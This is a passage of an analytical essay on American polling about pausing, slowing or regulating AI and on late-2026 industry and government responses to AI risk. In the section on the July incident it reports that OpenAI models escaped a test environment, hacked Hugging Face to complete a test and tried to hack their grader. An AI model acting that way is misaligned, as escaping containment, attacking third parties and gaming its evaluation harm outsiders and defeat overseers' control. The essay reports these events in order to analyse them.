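The wording also made standards easy to like. AIPI described them as providing guardrails that keep AI under human control, although it notes that researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. If developers cannot build such guardrails, a law that truly required them would stop many of the same systems as the ban. The ban's restrictions were obvious to voters, while AIPI described the standards by the safety they would bring. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. At least 48 percent must therefore have supported this restriction and also preferred standards to the ban, though the restriction and the ban have a lot in common.

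Campaigners for a ban do best when the only alternative is no regulation. Having no rules loses to every other option when the two are paired, so a company that wants no rules can best defend against a ban by proposing standards, preferably weak ones. It is unclear how well that would work. Voters preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, so they don't seem to accept every policy that sounds like oversight.

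### The same test with data centres

AIPI repeated the exercise with new data centres in the voter's own community. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose a local ban and 21 percent chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails on the AI they ran, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose to allow them.

These guardrails could include safety requirements, transparency rules and job protections such as retraining. They did not address electricity bills, water or noise. Some opponents of data centres may therefore object more to the AI industry than to having a data centre nearby, or the long list of protections may have sounded reassuring. A pollster could test which explanation is right by offering respondents cheaper electricity instead of AI rules.

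The nine-point lead for guardrails over a local ban barely exceeds its margin of error of about eight points. It comes almost entirely from Republicans, who chose guardrails by 54 to 29 percent. Democrats split evenly, 44 to 44, and independents chose guardrails by 42 to 41.

A short list of policy options can easily mislead readers about public support. The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that 72 percent of Democrats "would accept a local data center built alongside guardrails". But that figure comes from a question that offered only data centres with or without guardrails. When Democrats could also choose no data centre, only 44 percent chose the version with guardrails.

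### Slowing, stopping and pausing

In CBS News's September 2026 poll, Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. Most also worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Seventy-three percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 43 percent of Americans had that concern but did not choose to stop. This suggests that a clear view of the danger does not lead people to one particular remedy, though someone who is "somewhat concerned" might think the danger remote.

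A stop gets much more support when people consider it by itself. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. The two shares total 137 percent, so at least 37 percent of respondents supported both.

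Someone can consistently support both policies, because a country could pause first and then develop AI slowly under heavy regulation. But the two figures cannot show which policy people would choose if they could have only one. Campaigners for a pause could cite the 64 percent and campaigners for regulation the 73 percent, even though many of the same people are counted in both figures.

The evidence here gives little support to Harris's third step, in which believing that AI is inevitable discourages resistance. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority expected developers to build superhuman AI, but people still wanted a pause and strong regulation. They may have thought that AI was inevitable but could be delayed. Or they may have told the pollster what they wanted without much hope of getting it.

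In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal. According to Common Dreams, more than two-thirds agreed with it, about three times the share that chose a ban over standards in AIPI's poll. The September warnings may explain some of the difference, but AIPI also made voters choose between stopping and regulating, whereas Sanders and Casar offered both, with the halt on advanced AI lasting only until the rules were ready.

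### The first polls on a pause

Pollsters had already tried several wordings in April 2023, soon after the pause letter. YouGov used three, telling one group that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and found 58 to 61 percent in favour of a pause and 19 to 23 percent against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked 2,444 American adults a more neutral question, telling them only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. It estimated that 51 percent of adults supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it and 20 percent were neutral.

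Rethink Priorities thinks its neutral wording may explain the lower support. That is plausible, but one of YouGov's versions also included an argument against the pause and still got 60 percent support. Polls can also differ by more than this when their wording is almost the same. When Monmouth University asked in January 2023 whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 55 percent said yes. Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question three months later and estimated 70 percent. GPT-4 and the pause letter had come out in between, and the two pollsters recruited people differently. A gap of seven or ten points between polls is therefore weak evidence about the effect of wording.

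Answers to 2023 questions about the pace of AI development also varied with the options offered. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent of Americans in one survey thought development was too fast and 30 percent thought the pace was fine. In an AIPI poll from the same year, 72 percent preferred to slow development down and 8 percent to speed it up. Someone who thinks the current pace is fine may still choose "slower" when asked whether they prefer to slow down or speed up.

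Rethink Priorities also asked people what they thought others believed, which pollsters rarely do about AI. About 9 percent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, but on average people guessed that 18 percent thought so. This overestimate differs from the underestimates in the climate surveys, but it fits the general tendency to guess too high when the true figure is small. The result does not show whether people today underestimate the size of the majority who want AI to slow down.

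Putting these results next to one another makes the pattern easier to see:

| Poll | What people could choose or support | Support for halting |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause, alone | 51% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe, alone | 64% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A superintelligence ban and a halt until there are rules, alone | More than two-thirds |
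| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping, slowing down or one of two other options | 30% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

About half to two-thirds of respondents support stopping when the only alternative is not stopping, but fewer than a third do when a milder restraint is also offered. The polls differ in date, sample and wording, so only AIPI's two rows are closely comparable. Still, the other rows suggest that many supporters of a halt would accept something milder.

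### Which rules people prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to study which kinds of regulation people prefer. In this method, people choose between two proposals whose features a computer has set at random, so if they choose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the reason. The experiment covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked at either the national or the international level, giving eight possible designs. Participants considered proposals for the workplace, policing and warfare after reading about the benefits and risks in each.

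Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first roughly 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those that favoured innovation, a 12-point difference. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as strong.

These gaps are small compared with AIPI's 70-point lead for standards over no regulation, but Lundgren and Tallberg only tested proposals that regulated AI in some way. People gave even the less popular features average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. They seem to care less about how AI is regulated than about whether it is regulated at all. None of the eight designs was a pause, so the experiment can't show how much support one would have received.

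The preference for safety was strongest among people who thought AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. It did not depend on whether they were on the left or right. This fits the idea that people who see more danger want more caution, but it is only a correlation, like the similar finding by Bullock and colleagues.

The results for individual countries are less encouraging for an international agreement. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules. China was also the only country where the preference for safety over innovation was too weak to distinguish from zero. International regulation therefore appealed least in the two countries whose restraint matters most in a race, at least when the alternative was national regulation.

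American polls also show how much support depends on the alternative offered. When AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and gave arguments on both sides, Republicans favored the idea by 49 to 33 percent. But when a May 2026 Fox News poll made voters choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, six in ten Republicans chose acting independently. A Republican could easily hold both opinions, welcoming shared standards as long as the United States didn't have to wait for them.

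### Agreeing with a policy and accepting its cost

People can tell a pollster they support a pause without sacrificing anything, but an actual halt might delay a medicine that a patient is waiting for or reduce the value of a pension invested in AI companies. A question that mentions no downsides measures whether people like the idea. That is worth knowing, but it is weak evidence of how they would react once they had to give something up.

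AIPI's report says that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". But the wording of the three main choices includes no counterargument, such as a warning that standards might slow innovation or favour foreign competitors. Support was usually lower where AIPI included these objections elsewhere in the survey. It was 59 percent for testing models for national security risks, 65 percent for a formal review before release and 71 percent for mandatory safety tests, compared with 78 percent for standards over no regulation. The policies differ, so the objections may not explain the gap, but majorities supported all three policies even after reading the objections.

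Several other polls mentioned a drawback of caution and still found strong support for it. *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) reports a 2025 Harris poll in which 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23 percent wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

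Those costs are vague, though, and the first two questions made caution sound very attractive. Few people will say they want companies to be careless. A summer 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation was a tougher test. Its 1,202 participants considered the argument that regulation would harm innovation and were receptive to it, but bipartisan majorities still favoured five regulatory proposals then before Congress.

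This evidence suggests that many Americans would tolerate slower AI progress in exchange for safety, but it doesn't show how much they would give up. A pollster could ask about a specific sacrifice, such as a two-year delay in new medicines or $200 a year in lost income, and vary the amount at random to see where support drops below half. Even then, the answers might overstate what people would accept, since far more people in Tiede and colleagues' study said they would donate to a charity than actually did.

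### Who asks and who answers

Sponsors can influence a poll's results by choosing the questions. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, later paid for a survey on pausing. AIPI promises balanced wording and "no advocacy-push items", but it asked voters whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of more powerful AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Eighty-four percent agreed. The question combined a claim about the danger with a demand for action, so a voter who doubted the danger but wanted Congress to look into it had no accurate answer.

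Statements like this are also prone to agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. Pollsters usually reduce it by asking people to choose between two opposing statements or by giving a random half of them the opposite statement. AIPI's paired choices avoid most of this problem, so they are better evidence than the group's most quoted figure, the 86 percent who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".

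The respondents may also be unrepresentative. AIPI and Rethink Priorities used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys online. Pollsters give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, which corrects for traits such as age or education but not for traits they didn't measure, such as time spent online. The usual margin of error assumes a random sample, so AIPI's 4.2 points does not include this bias. AIPI says that its results came close to YouGov's when both asked the same questions in 2023. That is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov also recruits volunteers, so the two panels could share the same bias.

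Polls with stronger sampling give some support to the general picture. Fox News drew its May 2026 sample at random from a national list of voters, and most people in a nationally representative survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center wanted more regulation. RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 adults and found very strong support for monitoring AI. None of these polls tested AIPI's three pairings, but they make it unlikely that the broad support for regulation comes only from the kind of people who join survey panels.

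A harder problem is that many people have never thought about the question. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that its survey might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* gives good reason to take this warning seriously. In June 2026, 89 percent of its American respondents supported making companies publish safety test results, and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system. But when asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. People can sensibly want an inspector without knowing who it should be, but support might fall below a majority once a bill named one.

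### "Pause" against "redirect"

AIPI changed the alternatives to a ban, and Lundgren and Tallberg changed the contents of a law. None of these polls and experiments randomly assigned people to read the same policy described as a "pause" or as a way to "redirect" or "steer" AI, so the public's response to these labels, which campaigners argue about most, is still largely unknown.

In a simple experiment, everyone would read about a rule that no company may train a more powerful model until a regulator has approved its safety plan. A third would see the rule described as a pause, a third as steering AI in a safer direction, and a third without any label. With about 1,600 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Lundgren and Tallberg's sample was almost three times as large as these three groups combined.

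Researchers could test whether the name also affects which policies people consider. One group would read an article about pausing AI and another would read one about redirecting it. Both groups would then answer an open-ended question about what the government should do.

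## Warnings and responses from July to December 2026

Poll respondents choose among policy options that somebody else has written. In the second half of 2026, AI companies, their employees and the American government argued in public over which options to consider. People who build frontier AI openly called it dangerous, and many of them asked for a way to "pace" it, a word that began to compete with "pause" and "ban". These months came closer than any earlier period to a test of Harris's argument on AI itself, although the conditions were not controlled.

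### The escape and the employees' letter

In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had hacked it, but did not say whose system it was. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the hack. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing the models' capabilities when they left a closed test environment, reached the internet and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing the test.

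The incident made a danger vivid, but people drew different lessons about how to respond. OpenAI's main lesson was that security and safety must "keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities", which would require faster safety research but no slowdown in capabilities. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that no company could make AI safe by working in secret, and that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later concluded that companies had to slow down.

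A week after OpenAI's admission, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. The statement warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It adds that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

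This comes closer than any film to what Harris's fourth step requires, because the people learning about one another's worries were the ones competing in the race. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and each could see the others' names. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

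Less helpfully, the statement also made it common knowledge that developers should expect their rivals to keep going despite being worried. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that going slower would provide much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In an assurance game, expecting rivals to keep going is enough to keep everyone racing. The signatories seem to have understood this, since they asked for tools that would let companies and countries slow down together.

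Employees at the biggest AI companies did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they wanted the government to slow AI development. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, and news outlets in several countries reported that Anthropic was urging a global pause. *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes warnings that lose their remedy as they spread, but in both of these cases the coverage kept the remedy and left out that it was proposed as an option.

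### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had joined Anthropic because he wanted a more cautious approach. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

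Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The admission was awkward because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing. Coxon had tried to prevent the same suspicion about his own post by writing that it was not a stunt.

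The exchange gave outsiders better evidence about insiders' beliefs than about AI itself, but even those beliefs have to be inferred with care. Someone can sincerely say that AI "could" kill everyone whether they put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the median in the AI Impacts survey, or at 90 percent.

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind:

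- AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.
- The July incident showed a swarm of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and trying to hack the system that graded their performance.

He accepts that the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that a swarm with the same motives and greater abilities could do far more harm. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also reports that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

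Amodei then proposes three steps, which he says companies and governments could take out of order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
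3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step could ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. An evaluator who works for neither rival could confirm that a company is keeping its promise without telling competitors how its models work. This is easier between American companies than between governments, which would worry about spies.

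If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, Harris's argument is weakest at its second step. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, called slowing AI a "collective action problem" in an interview with NPR on 15 September (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). He had earlier told CNN that the car he was driving had "a gas pedal" and no brake. The phrase could describe either of two games. If companies would hold back once they were sure the others would too, evaluators might be enough. If each would still race, as in a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need a law that punishes racing. Clark's wish for a brake suggests the first game, but saying that it wants a brake doesn't show that a company would use one.

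### Why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023

Amodei writes that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models provide a lot of useful evidence about what can go wrong, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

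This argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but the 2023 pause letter had also asked developers to use the pause to write shared safety rules. More than three years later, the employees' statement said that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately. Governments and companies could have begun building those tools in 2023 without learning anything from the models, though it is unclear whether they would have done so when hardly anyone felt threatened.

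The essay also changes the remedy that Amodei had emphasised before the incident. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree, and the remedy was to get politics to move faster. By September, Amodei also wanted AI development to slow down. Both essays describe the same mismatch between the speeds of AI and politics, so the mismatch does not by itself determine which of the two should change.

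### The White House response

Two days after Amodei's September essay, *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) reported that the industry's leaders appeared "poised to slow down". On 29 September several of them went to the White House and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company xAI.

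*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

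Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The accord supports outside evaluators, as Amodei's plan does, but its terms as reported do not limit how fast companies develop AI. As in the game models, a company that intended to race would still have a motive to sign. Evaluators could reduce this problem if they were free to publish their findings.

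In June, before OpenAI's admission, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let federal officials evaluate their products before a wider release. His administration did not respond to the summer's warnings by making such evaluations compulsory. At the September ceremony, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

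On the same day, Trump issued an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He also asked Congress to write the new term into law. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence mean something much narrower by the word. If officials also use it for a program that sorts tax forms, a proposal to ban superintelligence may sound like a proposal to ban all AI. Nobody has measured whether the new term affects support for a ban, but an experimenter could easily do so by giving one definition to half of a sample and the other definition to the rest.

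### Congress, the midterms and China

Members of Congress had reasons to act on AI that did not depend on believing it might escape human control. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of articles in *Newsweek*, reports that competition with China was producing an unusually broad consensus about AI legislation on Capitol Hill, and that anger over data centres was forcing candidates onto unfamiliar political ground before the November midterms.

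The two pressures also favour different policies. A candidate who worries about China has reason to want more data centres, while one whose voters complain about electricity prices has reason to want fewer. Neither has much reason to write rules about how quickly AI may improve itself. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence addressed that danger directly, but at the end of November Amodei was still offering only "an early outline" of what a frontier AI law might contain.

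The American government took one small step with China in September, the month of a Chinese state visit, when the White House announced that it was moving to establish a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauds the move in a footnote to his second essay. The models of racing suggest that this is a sensible place to start, because an incident report is mostly about the danger and not who is ahead. A report would still reveal something about capabilities. If OpenAI had reported July's events through such a hotline, Chinese officials would have learned that its models were very good at hacking as well as hard to contain.

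A hotline does not require either country to slow down. Its value depends on honest reports, and a government might hide an incident that would embarrass it or expose a secret project. But if both governments did report incidents, they would share evidence of danger without having to rely on each other's campaigners or companies.

### A six-week delay and its effect

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a frontier AI law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. The law would also set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and allow the government to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

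Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also try a 14-day waiting period of its own.

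How much time does this buy? The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the delay and the waiting periods through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
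| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period can do more because it applies again to each new AI model, and the estimates in the table assume it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland warns the figures for the longer waiting period are very uncertain, and thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The AI Futures Project wants a pause, so it might play down weaker measures, but it calls the 14-day waiting period "non-negligible".

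If the estimate is roughly right, one company's six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or around one day for every seventeen. This is Clark's collective action problem in practice. A company that delays alone bears nearly the whole commercial cost, while dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. Countries that cut their emissions alone are in the same position. However, the figure leaves out some of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. Better security could stop thieves from copying the model, which would be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day.

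The delay may also signal to rivals that Anthropic is willing to give something up, which signing a voluntary accord does not. In an assurance game, that sacrifice can persuade a doubtful rival to hold back too, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gives the rival six weeks to catch up.

### How much time would be enough?

Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the AI Futures Project thinks that many years of slower progress are necessary.

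Amodei's own figures make his second step look insufficient. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If democratic countries slowed down by a year and China did not, they would use up their whole lead, and a two-year delay would put them well behind. Because he also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, he could get the extra time he hopes for only if China slowed down too or export controls held it back. This makes international coordination, the step he considers hardest to verify, much more important than its place at the end of his list suggests.

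The AI Futures Project draws a bolder conclusion from the same problem. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate an international slow-down. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, going as slowly as it could without losing. In an assurance game, a player who doubts the other's intentions but is willing to move first would use this strategy. The danger is what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which the laggard uses the leader's caution to catch up. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the United States could not wait very long to find out whether China would cooperate.

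The two sides also disagree about what to limit. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could measure computing power far more easily than danger, which would make it harder for companies to argue that their next model is safely below the limit. But like any agreed limit, a cap would need penalties to deter companies from exceeding it, as the natural threshold deterred players in the laboratory games.

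### What each word put up for discussion

By December, supporters of caution were using several words for what they wanted, and some of them rejected one another's.

| Word | Who used it | Policies that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Laboratory employees and Amodei | Evaluators inside companies, waiting periods, tools for verification |
| Pause | AI Futures Project | An immediate halt to AI research, followed by negotiations with China |
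| Ban | Sanders and Casar | Prohibition of superintelligence, with criminal penalties |
| Race with China | Members of Congress and, in part, Amodei | Export controls, keeping the American lead |

The word "pace" led people to discuss technical questions that they had mostly skipped in the 2023 argument about a pause. They began to argue about whether a company should wait 14 days or 90 before using a new model in its own research, a question that hardly arises if the only options are to go or stop. The word also suited people who wanted to keep their jobs in the industry. An employee could sign *Pacing the Frontier* and continue training models, because Amodei's version of pacing explicitly "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

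The objection to the "pace" framing is that someone who argues about the length of a waiting period has already accepted that companies will build the next model. Amodei says that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In the AIPI poll, a ban easily beat no regulation but lost heavily to mandatory standards. If "pace" becomes the moderate option in the real debate, as standards were in the poll, it could win over people who would otherwise have supported a ban, but it could just as easily win over people who would otherwise have opposed any restraint.

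The word "delay" had some influence of its own. Amodei used it in his essay, and it appeared in the headlines of Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). StanislavKrym wrote in a title that pretraining "Is Paused", which is equally accurate, since Anthropic had temporarily stopped one training run. But a reader who saw only that title might have thought that Amodei had given in to the campaigners he disagrees with, when he still opposed a halt to the whole field.

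Pacing also requires somebody to choose a speed, which a ban or a permanent halt does not. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation, but his three steps give the decisions to companies, evaluators and governments. Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of the laboratories and national governments, in which ordinary people would choose the pace. Members could study the evidence for weeks and hear experts disagree, which would probably help them understand the risks more clearly than a headline or a film would. Their independence would protect them from the companies' interests, but it would also leave them unable to enforce a decision unless governments gave them that power.

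Amodei's second essay also allows for some redirection. He says that the question was always how to build AI as well as whether to, and that people now need both to "steer in the right direction" and to slow down. Harris could accept nearly all of that, but the two would still disagree about how much the market can help.

### What changed people's minds

Insiders said publicly what they feared, their rivals and the public heard them, and the head of a leading company called for restraint and then delayed a training run. Harris could present these events as a case of clarity producing agency, but several other causes could have produced them.

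Amodei names the July incident as one of his two reasons for changing his mind, and there is no strong reason to doubt him. But the incident cannot explain why the companies started talking about a slow-down, because they had already done so earlier in the summer. Anthropic had published a post about the option of a pause, and Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had published one saying that an international organisation should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when necessary. The incident may have turned a slow-down from a future option into an immediate demand. It may also have persuaded people by making the danger seem real, as Engagious's focus groups suggest, without giving them a more accurate idea of its size.

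Commercial interest is harder to separate from conviction, because it can push a company toward caution or away from it. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that could go wrong, and warnings of danger can also make a product sound powerful. Rules that apply to every company might protect the leading one from reckless competitors. But delaying a model costs money. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", yet the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time.

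Amodei openly relies on commercial motives to spread good behaviour. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a rival might adopt outside evaluators to attract engineers, whether or not its leaders understood the danger any better. Clarity about the risk would then seem to have led the company to act, although competition for staff would explain much of the change.

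Electoral motives would explain the accord at least as well as a change in officials' understanding does. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterms, when most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A ceremony with the heads of the largest companies let him show that he was doing something about safety without binding an industry whose success he wanted to claim. The accord also followed weeks of news about security failures, which would have embarrassed any government close to an election.

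Public understanding may not have changed much, since most Americans in the Annenberg survey already wanted more regulation before the summer. The most visible change was among insiders, who learned that more than a thousand colleagues at rival companies wanted a way to slow down. Some may have suspected this before the employees' statement made it public. The statement appeared six weeks before Coxon resigned, so it cannot have been a response to his resignation.

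### What one episode can show

The order of events can rule out a few explanations, as it does for Coxon and the employees' statement, but it cannot show what would have happened if one of the events had not occurred. OpenAI's admission, the statement, the resignation, Amodei's first essay and the accord all fell within ten weeks, and many of the same people took part in several of them.

A single case can still count against a claim that allows no exceptions. If common knowledge of a danger always led quickly to joint restraint, the employees' statement should have led to an agreement to slow down. Four months later, there was only one company's delay and a voluntary accord that set no pace for development. Harris can reply that the heads of the companies never said they would hold back if the others did, or that four months is too short. The second reply has some force, because the nuclear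 powers took nine years to get from the Bravo test to a treaty. That reply is less reassuring if Amodei is right that a far more dangerous swarm could appear within a year.

The episode also shows that the head of a leading AI company can ask for slower progress, and delay one of his own models, without waiting for his rivals. Many people who believed that competition made restraint hopeless would not have predicted that. Still, the delay may not spread. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also wants to pace its progress, and what that means may become clearer in the first months of 2027. If OpenAI or Google postpones a training run after seeing Anthropic's delay, the companies will look more like players in an assurance game. If these rivals instead use the time to get ahead, Anthropic will have less reason to delay again.
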